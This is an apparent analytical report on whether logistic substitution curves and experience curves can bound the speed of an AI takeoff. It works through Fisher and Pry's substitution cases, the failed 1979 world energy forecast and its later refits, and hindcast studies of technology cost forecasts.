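# Modelling AI takeoff speed with logistic substitution and experience curves

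## What takeoff speed means, and the two kinds of curve

Takeoff is the passage from AI that does a modest share of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, or more. Its length determines how much time governments, firms and researchers would have to notice and respond. Opinions about that length differ widely. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. AI Impacts, a research group, considers those labels close to common usage.

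Technology forecasters have long used two regularities that might narrow the range. New technologies often replace old ones along an S-shaped curve, and costs often fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If AI followed either pattern, the historical record might set a minimum length for a takeoff. That depends first on what is supposed to be growing.

### Measuring a takeoff

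Capability takeoff is how fast AI's abilities grow during the passage, and impact takeoff is how fast its effects on the economy and society grow. Impact can lag capability by years. For example, a model may be able to do an accountant's work long before accounting firms reorganise around it and clients trust the results.

Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed measuring takeoff speed by capability, as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily do 100% of them. AI could "readily" do a task if handing it over would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and rearranging workflows, whether or not anyone has actually done so.

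Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measured impact instead. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%, against roughly 3% today. Without the condition on timing, any one-year doubling would pass the test, because it sits inside a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles (so long as output isn't shrinking). Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of general AI before anybody built the real thing, and that version would already transform the economy.

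A takeoff can count as fast under Christiano's doubling test even when growth has no sudden jumps. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Suppose the ordinary part grows 3% a year and the AI part, starting from almost nothing, grows tenfold every year. When total output begins its first one-year doubling, the AI part is only about an eighth the size of the rest, and output has risen by only about 26% over the preceding four years. This takeoff counts as fast under the test, although the AI part has followed a smooth exponential throughout.

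Davidson guessed that, if developers manage to align advanced AI with human intentions, capability takeoff would take around three years, while actual deployment would take around ten years to climb from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. So a curve could describe deployment well and still give no information about the speed of capability takeoff.

### Logistic substitution

The S-curve of replacement comes from John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric. Their 1971 paper, *A simple substitution model of technological change*, started from three assumptions, which Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil set out in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*. The first is that many technological advances replace one way of satisfying a need with another. The second is that new technologies often replace old ones completely. The third is that the fractional rate at which the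 new replaces the old is proportional to how much of the old remains.

The third assumption does the mathematical work. Let $f$ be the new technology's share of the market, so that $1-f$ is the share of the old. Then

$$\frac{df}{dt} = k\,f\,(1-f)$$

where $k$ is a constant. While $f$ is small, $1-f$ is close to 1 and the share grows exponentially at rate $k$. As $f$ approaches 1 there is little left to replace, and growth dies away. The product $f(1-f)$ is largest at $f = 1/2$, which makes the halfway mark the inflection point, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. The level at which the curve flattens, here 100% of the market, is its ceiling.

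To solve the equation, move everything containing $f$ to one side. Since $1/[f(1-f)]$ equals $1/f + 1/(1-f)$, integrating gives

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = k\,(t - t_h)$$

where $t_h$ is the time at which the new technology holds half the market. The quantity on the left is the log-odds of the share. Plotted against time it is a straight line with slope $k$, and this is what made the method so attractive to forecasters: they could lay a ruler along the early data and read off the future. Rearranged, the same equation is the logistic curve, $f = 1/(1+e^{-k(t-t_h)})$.

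Fisher and Pry summarised the speed of a substitution by its takeover time, the time the new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its market. The odds are 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, so the log-odds rise by $\ln 9 - \ln(1/9) = \ln 81$. The takeover time is therefore $\ln(81)/k$, or about $4.4/k$.

If a new product has 5% of its market in one year and 10% two years later, its log-odds go from −2.94 to −2.20, so $k$ is about 0.37 per year and the takeover time is about 11.8 years. The product should reach half the market 7.9 years after the first measurement and 90% after 13.8 years. This forecast is sensitive to small changes in the early measurements. The takeover time would have been 13.9 years if the second measurement had been 9%, and 10.3 years if it had been 11%.

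In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, written for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, Peterka and Fleck (1978) gave separate explanations for why $k$ should stay constant. Fleck treated adoption as social learning, in which many small, unrelated decisions spread much as an infection does. Peterka argued that an industry needs profits to expand, so the more profitable technology grows faster, and its share follows a logistic curve if the difference in profitability holds steady for a long time. According to the volume's introduction, both accounts have a weakness. Peterka's relies on the strong assumption that profit differences stay steady for decades, and in Fleck's the critical parameters "have to be measured post hoc". Neither account therefore provides a way to calculate a substitution's speed from measurements made before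 it begins.

### Fisher and Pry's seventeen cases

Fisher and Pry collected data on seventeen substitutions, mostly of materials and industrial processes. The takeover times that Peterka and Fleck reprinted run from 8.25 to 58 years, with a median of 26. Some of these times are listed below, with the value of $k$ each implies.

| Substitution | Takeover time (years) | Year of 50% share | $k$ per year |
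|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 0.08 |
| Margarine for butter | 56 | 1957 | 0.08 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 0.10 |
| Titanium dioxide for lead and zinc oxide paint pigments | 26 | 1949 | 0.17 |
| Organic for inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 | 0.23 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 0.42 |
| Detergent for soap, United States | 8.75 | 1951 | 0.50 |
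| Detergent for soap, Japan | 8.25 | 1962 | 0.53 |

To compare them all on one graph, Fisher and Pry rescaled time. For each case they measured time from the halfway year, $t_h$, and divided it by half the takeover time, $t_s$, giving $\tau = 2(t-t_h)/t_s$. The logistic equation then becomes $f/(1-f) = 9^{\tau}$, with no free parameters. This curve passes through 10% at $\tau = -1$, 50% at 0 and 90% at 1. The seventeen sets of data fell close to it. The main outliers were points for synthetic rubber, which a large American effort had pushed forward during the Second World War.

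The picture is striking, but it is evidence only about the shape of the curves. Rescaling removes the halfway year and the takeover time from each case, and those are the two numbers that somebody asking about speed wants to know. Even the evidence about shape is loose. Peterka and Fleck remarked that the data were generally too coarse to tell a logistic from other possible curves, and that they kept the logistic because it was simple.

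The regularity is also found in market shares, not in total production. A material's total production fluctuates with wars and recessions, while its share changes smoothly. A substitution curve could therefore at best describe the fraction of cognitive work that AI does, not how much cognitive work is done in total.

In the year their paper appeared, Pry chaired a committee on forecasting for the US Department of Defense, with Fisher among its members. In its report, the National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971), the committee restricted substitution forecasting to the *use* of materials and excluded improvements in their properties or performance. Later users of the method tended to be less blunt about its scope. In the terms of the takeoff debate, this restriction makes substitution forecasting a tool for impact takeoff.

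Davidson's guess about deployment can be placed directly on this scale. On a logistic curve, the climb from 20% to 95% takes $\ln(76)/k$, or about $4.3/k$, which is nearly the same as a takeover time. A ten-year deployment of AI would therefore be about as fast as the switch to basic oxygen steelmaking, which is towards the fast end of Fisher and Pry's list but slower than detergent. His capability measure is harder to place because a logistic curve never reaches 100%. A forecaster would have to choose an endpoint of 95% or 99%, and going from 20% to 99% takes over a third longer than going from 20% to 95%.

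The committee stated the method's basic assumption as "substitution, once started, will proceed inexorably to conclusion". Forecasters were to fit the curve only after establishing that a new technology really was displacing an old one. Fisher and Pry's list is similarly selective, containing only substitutions that had succeeded or were far enough along to look as if they would. Such a sample can show what successful replacements look like, but not how often a promising start leads to one.

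Other records contain many exceptions. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, examined ten transitions between generations of the equipment that prints circuits onto chips, from 1972 to 2009. Each new generation performed better, and customers knew about it and were eager for better performance, yet some generations took over rapidly, some slowly and some never. Adner and Kapoor explain this by distinguishing a technology's performance as developed from its performance as used. An excellent electric car is still a nuisance to own where there is nowhere to charge it, and meanwhile makers of petrol engines and fuels keep improving their products. Such improvement of the old technology has long been called the sailing-ship effect. Dattee and colleagues built a simulation in which this defensive surge delays the replacement. They also pointed to markets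 such as memory chips and home video, where sales of the old product dropped suddenly once its successor took off. Classical diffusion models do not reproduce this lopsided pattern.

Fisher and Pry's figures for synthetic rubber in the United States, one of their original seventeen cases, imply a share of about 83% by 1977. According to *Natural rubber has a future after all*, an article from the late 1970s, synthetic rubber then had two-thirds of the world market, and natural rubber, which made better radial tyres, was keeping a "possibly permanent share". This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because it covered the United States rather than the world. But the model rules out a permanent share for the old technology.

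### Experience curves and time trends

The second regularity concerns cost. The experience curve, or Wright's law, takes its name from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who described it for aircraft production in 1936. In its usual form,

$$C = C_1 X^{-b}$$

where $X$ is the cumulative number of units produced so far, $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $C$ is the cost at $X$, and $b$ is a constant. Doubling $X$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$ wherever on the curve the doubling happens. The percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, $1 - 2^{-b}$, is the learning rate. With $b = 0.32$ it is 20%, and ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in cumulative output, bring cost down to 11% of where it began. Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of accumulated volume, as Lyneis (1993), in *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion*, did, because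 the curve then becomes a straight line with slope $-b$.

This formula doesn't include time, so a forecaster also needs to predict production to say when a cost will reach some level. The curve has no ceiling or inflection point. Cost keeps falling, but because each doubling takes more units to complete, it falls more slowly per unit.

The rival rule is the time trend, under which cost or performance changes by a fixed percentage each year no matter how much anybody produces:

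$$C = C_0 e^{-mt}$$

Here $C_0$ is the initial cost and $m$ is the yearly rate of decline. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though it describes rising performance rather than falling cost. According to the National Materials Advisory Board's committee, such extrapolations assume that the forces that produced past rates of advance will keep producing the same rates.

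In ordinary times the two rules are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$, the experience curve becomes a time trend with $m = bg$. Suppose $b = 0.32$ and cumulative production grows 25% a year. Both rules then describe a cost that falls about 7% a year, and no amount of such data can show which is right. If cumulative production then starts doubling every year, the experience curve implies that cost falls 20% a year, or two-thirds over five years, while the time trend still implies about 7% a year, or 30% over five years.

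This is the case that matters for takeoff, because most scenarios involve a surge of investment, or of AI labour, into AI research. Forecasters who trust the time trend will expect progress to continue at roughly its old pace through the surge, while those who trust the experience curve will expect it to speed up. The size of the speed-up depends on what counts as cumulative production, which for AI could be chips made, computation used for training or research done.

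### What would count as a bound

A bound on takeoff gives a shortest plausible duration and the probability that takeoff lasts at least that long, such as 90%. Davidson's 2023 estimates have this form. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance to a capability takeoff of under three months, which amounts to a 90% bound of three months. When he timed takeoff by the tasks in AI research rather than those in the whole economy, the 90% bound lengthened to a year. He said these numbers were not robust, especially the three-month figure. He based them on a model of investment, computing power and research, and adjusted the results by judgement. This report asks whether the historical curves can support a firmer bound.

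The fastest of Fisher and Pry's seventeen substitutions took 8.25 years. If AI's takeover of cognitive work were an eighteenth draw from the same population, it would have a one in eighteen chance of being the fastest, and so about a 94% chance of taking longer than 8.25 years.

This bound doesn't hold for substitutions outside the list. Adner and Kapoor mention new technologies that came to dominate their markets "in a matter of quarters", among them the rotary kiln in cement production and transistors in minicomputers. A sample that included those cases would have a much shorter minimum time. Leaving out failed substitutions doesn't weaken the bound, since a replacement that never finishes is little evidence of speed. But the seventeen substitutions weren't chosen at random, and two of them are the same product in different countries. Even a sound version of this bound would apply only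 to deployment, and capability could still improve faster.

A curve can do better only if its ceiling is known, and early data rarely reveal it. For the product that went from 5% to 10% in two years, logistic curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% both fit the two points exactly. After four years the curves give shares of 18% and 19%, a difference that measurement error could hide, but after ten years they give 43% and 69%. A market share cannot exceed 100%, but performance has no such guaranteed limit. The committee that Pry chaired warned against imagined limits, recalling early investigators who had taken the speed of sound as the upper limit for aircraft. A forecaster who makes the same mistake about AI will predict a slowdown that never comes, and the resulting bound will be too long.

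The curve also needs a stable rate, whether that is $k$, the learning rate or the yearly percentage of a time trend. The wartime switch to synthetic rubber shows that a determined government can disrupt a substitution partway through. AI that helps with AI research could also raise the rate of its own improvement, in which case a rate measured earlier would understate the later speed.

Finally, a bound needs a relevant comparison group, because its probability can only come from past cases. Margarine and detergent were both household goods that displaced an older product made from fats, yet their takeover times differ by a factor of more than six. Using margarine as the model for AI gives a takeover time of half a century, while using detergent gives less than a decade. The formula is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them.

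## World energy: the 1979 substitution forecast and what happened

World energy is the most ambitious test that logistic substitution has had. The record covers more than a century and several successive replacements, and Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic (1979), of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), used it to make predictions specific enough to check. Energy forecasters usually built detailed models of prices, demand and resources. Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought such models normally failed over periods as long as fifty years, so they looked only for regularities in market shares. They treated wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for a single market.

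### From two competitors to five

Fisher and Pry's equation works because it covers only two technologies, so if one share follows a logistic curve, the other does too. This stops being true with three technologies. Coal was still taking share from wood when oil began taking share from coal, so coal's share rose and then fell, which no logistic curve does.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore gave every source three phases. A source follows a rising logistic curve while it grows and a falling one while it declines. Between the two comes saturation, when its share isn't logistic at all. The calculation goes like this:

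1. List the sources in order of arrival. For each one that is steadily growing or declining, fit a straight line to the log-odds of its share, $\ln[f_i/(1-f_i)] = a_i t + b_i$.
2. Find the oldest source whose share is still rising. This is the saturating source, $j$, and it receives whatever the others leave: $f_j = 1 - \sum_{i \neq j} f_i$.
3. Follow the log-odds of that residual share, $y_j$, which bend over, peak and turn down. Saturation ends when the ratio $y_j''/y_j'$ is smallest, which is when the falling line bends least for its steepness. From then on the source declines along a straight line with the slope it had at that moment.
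4. Make the next-oldest source the saturating one, and repeat.

Suppose an old source has 20% of the market and is declining, a new one has 10% and is growing, both with a rate constant of 0.05 per year, and a third source in the middle holds the remaining 70%. The middle source's share is 71% after ten years, 68% after twenty and 52% after forty. This peak and fall are calculated entirely from the other two sources' shares, without fitting a curve to the middle source.

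Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no theory behind the rule that ends saturation; they adopted it because it suited a number of past substitutions. They also assumed that only one source saturates at a time, and that newcomers have no effect on a source already in decline. The last assumption means that a declining fuel can never recover. It also guaranteed that the curves for declining fuels wouldn't move when they nearly doubled the assumed growth rate of nuclear power, a result they called "very refreshing, if unexpected".

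### A century of close fit

Marchetti and Nakicenovic used 60 data sets to produce about 300 examples, covering the world, individual countries and smaller systems such as electricity generation. The fit was so consistently good that they chose which examples to publish mainly for their teaching value. In the world series, which ran from 1860 to 1974, coal, oil and gas had all spread at almost the same rate. At that rate a source needs about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, which they called the system's time constant. This corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.046 per year and a takeover time of about 96 years, compared with 58 years for the slowest case on Fisher and Pry's list. The takeover time is notional because, according to the study, competition from newer sources limits each source to a maximum share of 60% to 70%.

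Wars and depressions had little visible effect on each energy source's share of the market. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote, "It is as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock."

Three hundred good fits are weaker evidence than three hundred independent cases would be, because the cases overlap. World oil consumption includes American and German oil consumption, and the same few fuels appear repeatedly. The data included only three new energy sources from which to judge how fast one can spread worldwide.

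Marchetti and Nakicenovic ran a hindcast, fitting the curves using only the years 1900 to 1920 and comparing the results with the next fifty years. The agreement was very good except for gas, which ended about 7 percentage points off. They considered this respectable for a fifty-year forecast that started from a 2% share and spanned a depression and a war. But the error is large relative to gas's market share, which was only about 20% in 1970. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because they had already seen the whole record when they settled on their rules.

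They warned that a new energy source often grows very fast at first because it runs on capital drawn from the rest of the economy, an "investment in faith". Once the new industry has to pay its own way, growth slows to a lower and steadier rate. This kink usually appears by the time a source has 2% or 3% of the market, although gas sometimes kept its faster early growth up to 10%. A forecaster who sees no kink has to suspect that one is still coming and guess the later rate from other substitutions in the same system. The same caution would apply to AI's share of any market while investors are still covering much of the cost.

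The model also can't predict when a new technology will appear. Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought this mattered little at the world level, where a new technology with a 100-year time constant hardly affects existing ones for the first fifty years. They advised more caution in a country like West Germany, where the time constant was only 20 or 30 years.

The 1979 paper called nuclear power the weakest point of its forecast. Nuclear's share was still too small to reveal a slope, so the paper deliberately assumed a modest 6% of world energy for the year 2000, with 10% as an alternative. It also included a hypothetical source, "Solfus", to stand for solar power or fusion, and simply gave it the same rate as nuclear.

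### What they predicted and what happened

Three predictions in the 1979 forecast contradicted most other forecasts of the time. Coal would disappear fairly rapidly as a primary source of energy. Natural gas would become dominant over the following fifty years. Solar, geothermal and fusion power would remain negligible throughout that period because the energy system's lead times were so long.

The gas forecast is easy to reproduce. Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy, writes in *The Pace of Energy Transitions* that gas took seventy years, from 1900 to 1970, to rise from 1% of world energy to 20%. This rise gives a $k$ of 0.046, which matches the rate implied by the 100-year time constant. Extending the same straight line for thirty more years puts gas at 50% in 2000.

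It reached about 25%. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008) added the later data to Marchetti's curves in *Energy scenarios* and found "an astonishing deviation". The table compares the predicted and observed shares for the end of the century with Smil's figures for the early 1970s and the shares for 2025.

| Fuel | Early 1970s | Predicted for 2000 | Observed around 2000 | Observed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
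| Oil | 48% | 25% | 37% | 33% |
| Natural gas | 20% | 52% | 25% | 25% |
| Coal | 27% | 10% | 25% | 28% |

Because shares add up to 100%, the forecast's 27-point overestimate for gas was matched by underestimates of 12 points for oil and 15 for coal. A forecaster who assumed that the shares of the early 1970s would never change would have missed by 11 points on oil, 5 on gas and 2 on coal, a total of 18 points against 54 for the substitution model. The historical series aren't perfectly consistent with one another, but no plausible correction would close that gap.

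The model had followed the data closely for more than a hundred years, but about 25 years after the data ended, its forecast was less accurate than an assumption of no change. The good fit showed that substitution rates were steady between 1860 and 1974, but not how long they would stay steady, because the curve has no term for whatever kept them steady.

National forecasts were wrong too. The curves for West Germany showed oil virtually gone by 2000, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wondered what cars would run on, but cars there still ran on petrol and diesel that year.

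Smil's figures show coal's share falling below 24% in 2000 and then recovering to nearly 29% by 2008, largely because of China and India. The model's rules do not allow a declining fuel to regain share.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts fossil fuels at 86% of world supply in 2025. Oil supplied 201 exajoules (EJ), coal 166 and gas 151, out of a total of just over 600, according to figures copied from the review in DB2's forum post *The 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy is now out*. Nuclear power supplied about 5%, so the modest guess of 6% for 2000 was about right. The US Atomic Energy Commission did far worse. In 1974 it expected the United States to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Smil's *Energy at the Crossroads* (2006), but the country ended up with 81.5.

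The solar prediction has held up better than the other two. Renewables other than hydropower added 3.3 EJ in 2025, and solar, which grew by 30%, provided 71% of that increase, according to *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), a summary by Ember, a think tank that helps produce the review. These figures imply that solar produced about 10 EJ, or 1.7% of world supply.

This figure depends heavily on how energy is counted. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in Carbon Brief that the review now counts all the energy in fossil fuels, most of which is lost as waste heat, but only the electricity from solar panels. Marchetti and Nakicenovic converted nuclear electricity into the fuel needed to generate it, at an efficiency of 33%. If solar, wind and hydropower were converted the same way, solar's share would be between 4% and 5%.

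Either way, solar's share was still small 46 years into the fifty-year period. But the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* attributed more than a quarter of that year's increase in world energy supply to solar, more than to any other source.

### Why the shares stopped moving

Smil's explanation is that the world changed after 1973, the year of the first oil shock. In a passage quoted by Devezas and colleagues, he wrote that many forces then "began reshaping the system on a massive scale", and that substitution gave way to largely stable shares. He suggested several causes, including the resurgence of coal, the nuclear industry's troubles, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's unexpectedly rapid efficiency gains. On this view, Marchetti was wrong to think that nothing could push the system off its course.

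Marchetti and Nakicenovic had considered the oil shock and dismissed it. They argued that similar price changes in the past had not altered the rates of substitution, and that political moods had swung many times without affecting the curves. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence they had, but they missed how strongly people would respond this time by using less energy. The US Department of the Interior made the same mistake in 1972, when it extended twenty years of steady growth and forecast that the country would use 201 EJ in 2000; actual use was 105 EJ. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) summarises a paper by Craig, Gadgil and Koomey that reviewed such failures. One of their lessons was "Do not assume fixed laws of human behavior."

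Slower growth in total demand may help to explain why the shares stopped changing. A new energy source can gain share in a fast-growing market by supplying most of the new demand, without anyone having to close a mine or scrap a power station. When demand grows slowly, it can gain share at the same rate only by displacing equipment that still works. Smil put the cost of replacing the world's oil infrastructure at well over $5 trillion, which gives its owners a strong reason to keep running it.

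Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who has used logistic curves for decades, sees the first deviations in coal and gas in the mid-1960s, which is awkward for an explanation that starts in 1973. If he's right, coal and gas were already departing from the curves during the last decade of the data that Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted, and they described that fit as apparently perfect. Modis judged this by looking at the plots, and small departures are easier to see in hindsight. At the very least, his dating suggests that forecasters may not be able to tell that a trend is changing while it happens.

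The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz offers a more radical diagnosis in *More and More and More*, arguing that energy sources have mostly accumulated. A review in La Vie des idées (2024) describes his case that substitution is the wrong way to tell the story, and in CNRS News' *The myth of energy transition* (2025) Fressoz explains why coal and oil never replaced wood. The quantities support him. Smil estimates that the use of wood, charcoal and crop residues roughly doubled during the twentieth century, and Evans and Nam report that coal, oil, gas, nuclear and hydropower all reached record levels in 2025. These figures don't refute a model of shares, since a fuel's share can fall while its use rises, but they do mean that the old sources remained in use and coal could therefore come back.

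### Refitting after the miss

According to Modis, supporters of the model generally dismissed the deviations, expecting the system to reabsorb them soon, and work from IIASA still used the model unchanged as late as 2002. Later attempts to save the model involved changing its list of competing energy sources.

Devezas and colleagues merged oil and gas into a single source, arguing that the two fuels have similar origins and that the same companies often extract both and move them by pipeline. They also added energy efficiency as a competitor. If the world produces 1.5 times as much economic output per unit of energy as it did in 1960, a fuel with a 45% share is counted as 30%, and the other 15 percentage points go to efficiency. With these changes, the logistic pattern seems to continue after 1973.

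The repair has drawbacks. Nobody buys efficiency by the tonne, and its "share" depends on the starting year and on estimates of world output. The curves for the years up to 2020 were fitted partly to official projections, which can't confirm a model as observations can. The forecasts also depended heavily on the adjustment. In a related statistical extrapolation, renewables and nuclear power reached 60% of the mix in about 2040 with the efficiency correction and in 2100 without it.

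Modis is blunter about the old model, calling it "unquestionably no longer valid", and starts again with data from 1965. His first refit, *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, appeared in 2019 and used data up to 2017. It grouped coal with oil and gas with hydropower. His second, Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, added three years of data, which the publisher had meanwhile restated in different units, and separated gas from hydropower again. Here is what the two imply for renewables other than hydropower:

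| | Share in 2025 | Share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| First refit (data to 2017) | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Second refit (data to 2020) | 10% | 28% |

The same forecaster, using the same method on almost the same period, changed his forecast for 2050 by a factor of five. These renewables had a share of about 6% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, but accounting rules have changed since the forecasts were made, so neither can be scored exactly.

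Refitting is reasonable because forecasters should learn from new data. Modis got one forecast right with the second refit. He expected solar to overtake wind after 2024, and solar generated more electricity than wind for the first time in 2025. But forecasting four or five years ahead is much less ambitious than what Marchetti and Nakicenovic were attempting.

The method leaves the forecaster too much freedom. Modis says he looked for combinations of fuels that would yield straight lines. Six energy sources can be grouped in 203 ways, and the forecaster can also choose the year in which the data begin. With that many options, a forecaster can usually find reasonably straight lines even if the underlying process is not logistic. The justifications for the groupings came afterwards, and they conflict. Devezas and colleagues group oil with gas because of geology and pipelines, while Modis groups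 oil with coal because both pollute heavily.

Modis also holds that logistic growth runs to completion under "natural" conditions, but that wars, ill-conceived government decisions and major technological breakthroughs can cause deviations. These exceptions are so broad that almost any failed forecast can be explained as an interruption. He argues that breakthroughs in artificial intelligence would not disturb most of his energy forecasts, because the data already include the beginnings of the technology. This assumes that AI's later effects will resemble its early ones, but whether they will is the question a takeoff forecast is meant to answer.

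Refitted logistic curves can therefore still describe the past, but refitting abandons the assumption that made them useful for long forecasts, which is that rates stay constant once established. Marchetti and Nakicenovic needed this assumption to forecast fifty years ahead. If the rates of 1860 to 1974 could change without warning, so can the rates fitted since 1965. Modis gives error ranges for total energy use but not for the shares of individual sources, saying that their extra uncertainties "cannot be reliably quantified". Without those ranges, the forecast can't provide the probability needed to put a bound on takeoff.

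### The hundred-year constant as a speed limit

Gas rose and coal fell more slowly than the model's curves implied. Most of the model's errors likewise overestimated the speed of change, which doesn't undermine its use for setting a minimum duration. No energy source has yet gone from 1% to 50% of world supply in less than the 100 years that Marchetti and Nakicenovic found, so their time constant still holds as a minimum.

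Solar's share of world energy supply rose from about 1.3% to 1.7% in 2025, more than five times as fast, in log-odds, as a 100-year time constant allows. If that pace continued, solar would take about 18 years to go from 1% to 50%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's kink is a good reason not to expect this, because solar's share is still in the range where they found early growth to be misleading.

Smaller energy systems already change much faster. Ember reports that solar went from 3% to 22% of Pakistan's electricity in four years, which corresponds to a takeover time of about eight years. The hundred-year takeover time therefore seems to be a property of the world energy system as a whole, with its mines, pipelines, refineries and engines, rather than of energy technologies themselves.

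Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that gas often grew unusually fast at first, and suggested that this was because it could use existing distribution networks, so suppliers had to build only the trunk lines. AI is in a similar position, at least for office work, since it reaches users through computers and networks they already own. Its suppliers still have to build data centres and power stations, and its customers still have to reorganise their work, but much of the kind of construction that made energy transitions slow has already been done.

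## Experience curves tested across industries

Cost records cover many products, from beer to memory chips, while the studies of world energy covered a single system with a handful of fuels. Since 2013, researchers have run thousands of hindcasts on these records and measured how far forecasts usually miss. They can use those errors to attach a probability to a forecast, which was not possible in the energy studies.

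### From one aeroplane to dozens of industries

In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), Theodore Wright set out the experience curve for a given model of plane built in a given plant. The learning rate usually linked to his work is 20%. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only the manufacture of a fixed design and attributed the labour savings to better tools and workers' growing experience. In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (1956), Asher examined whether a straight line on logarithmic axes described aircraft costs accurately.

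Modern forecasters assume that the experience curve holds for whole industries and across many successive designs. This is a much stronger claim than Wright's, and AI forecasts depend on it because developers keep replacing their models with new ones.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the stronger claim on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They compared six rules for predicting the cost of one unit:

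- a time trend
- an experience curve
- an experience curve with a one-year lag
- Goddard's rule, in which cost depends on annual production, as it would if economies of scale drove progress
- a rule by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen that combines annual and cumulative production
- a rule by the economist William Nordhaus that combines cumulative production with a time trend

Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts for each technology from many starting years, fitting each rule to all the data from before that year. Nordhaus's rule fitted the past well but made large, erratic errors about the future, so they dropped it. The other five rules performed similarly and produced 37,745 forecast errors in total. According to a formula the researchers fitted to these errors, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty.

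The experience curve gave the most accurate forecasts, and the time trend was almost as accurate. Goddard's rule was the least accurate at short horizons, while the time trend and the rule by Sinclair and colleagues did less well at long ones. Accuracy varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules, and beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Knowing which technology AI resembles would therefore help a forecaster more than knowing which rule is right.

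### Why forecast errors grow

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested only the time trend, but it also derived how large the trend's forecast errors should be. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The yearly declines ranged from about 1% for carbon black to 57% for DNA sequencing. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, each from six years of data.

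Their model is a random walk with drift:

$$\ln C_{t+1} = \ln C_t - m + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $m$ is the average yearly decline in the logarithm of cost, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock whose standard deviation $K$ is the technology's volatility. With an ordinary trend line, cost tends to return to the line after a bad year, but in a random walk the effect is permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive this year, the random walk's forecast for every later year also rises by 15%.

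Uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon, $h$, for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and after $h$ years their sum has variance $K^2h$. The forecaster also has to estimate $m$ from a limited record. With $n$ past yearly changes, the estimate has variance $K^2/n$, and because any mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year, it adds $K^2h^2/n$ to the variance of the forecast. The total is

$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{n}\right)$$

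The variance from the uncertain rate (the second term) exceeds the variance from future shocks (the first term) once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. In a twenty-year forecast from six years of data ($n = 5$), it is four times as large.

In the hindcasts, squared errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by letting each year's shock depend partly on the previous year's. They set the strength of this link at 0.63 to match the errors, although estimates from the individual series were nearer 0.25. The ranges therefore depend partly on a correction fitted to the same forecasts whose errors it explains. However, the model used this single value for all 53 technologies and still matched the errors well at nearly every horizon up to twenty years. Beyond about eleven years, progress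 tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Solar modules show how this produces a ten-year range. In 2013 they cost \$0.82 per watt, with $m = 0.10$, $K = 0.15$ and 33 yearly changes on record. The central forecast for 2023 is $0.82 \times e^{-1}$, or \$0.30. The variance is $0.0225 \times (10 + 100/33)$, or 0.29, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54, and the link between successive shocks raises that to 0.73. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by about 4.2. The same calculation for other years gives:

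| Year | Central forecast (per watt) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | \$0.74 | \$0.55 to \$1.00 |
| 2018 | \$0.50 | \$0.20 to \$1.25 |
| 2023 | \$0.30 | \$0.07 to \$1.26 |
| 2030 | \$0.15 | \$0.02 to \$1.13 |

Even after ten years of expected improvement, the model leaves about an 8% chance that modules cost more than they did at the start.

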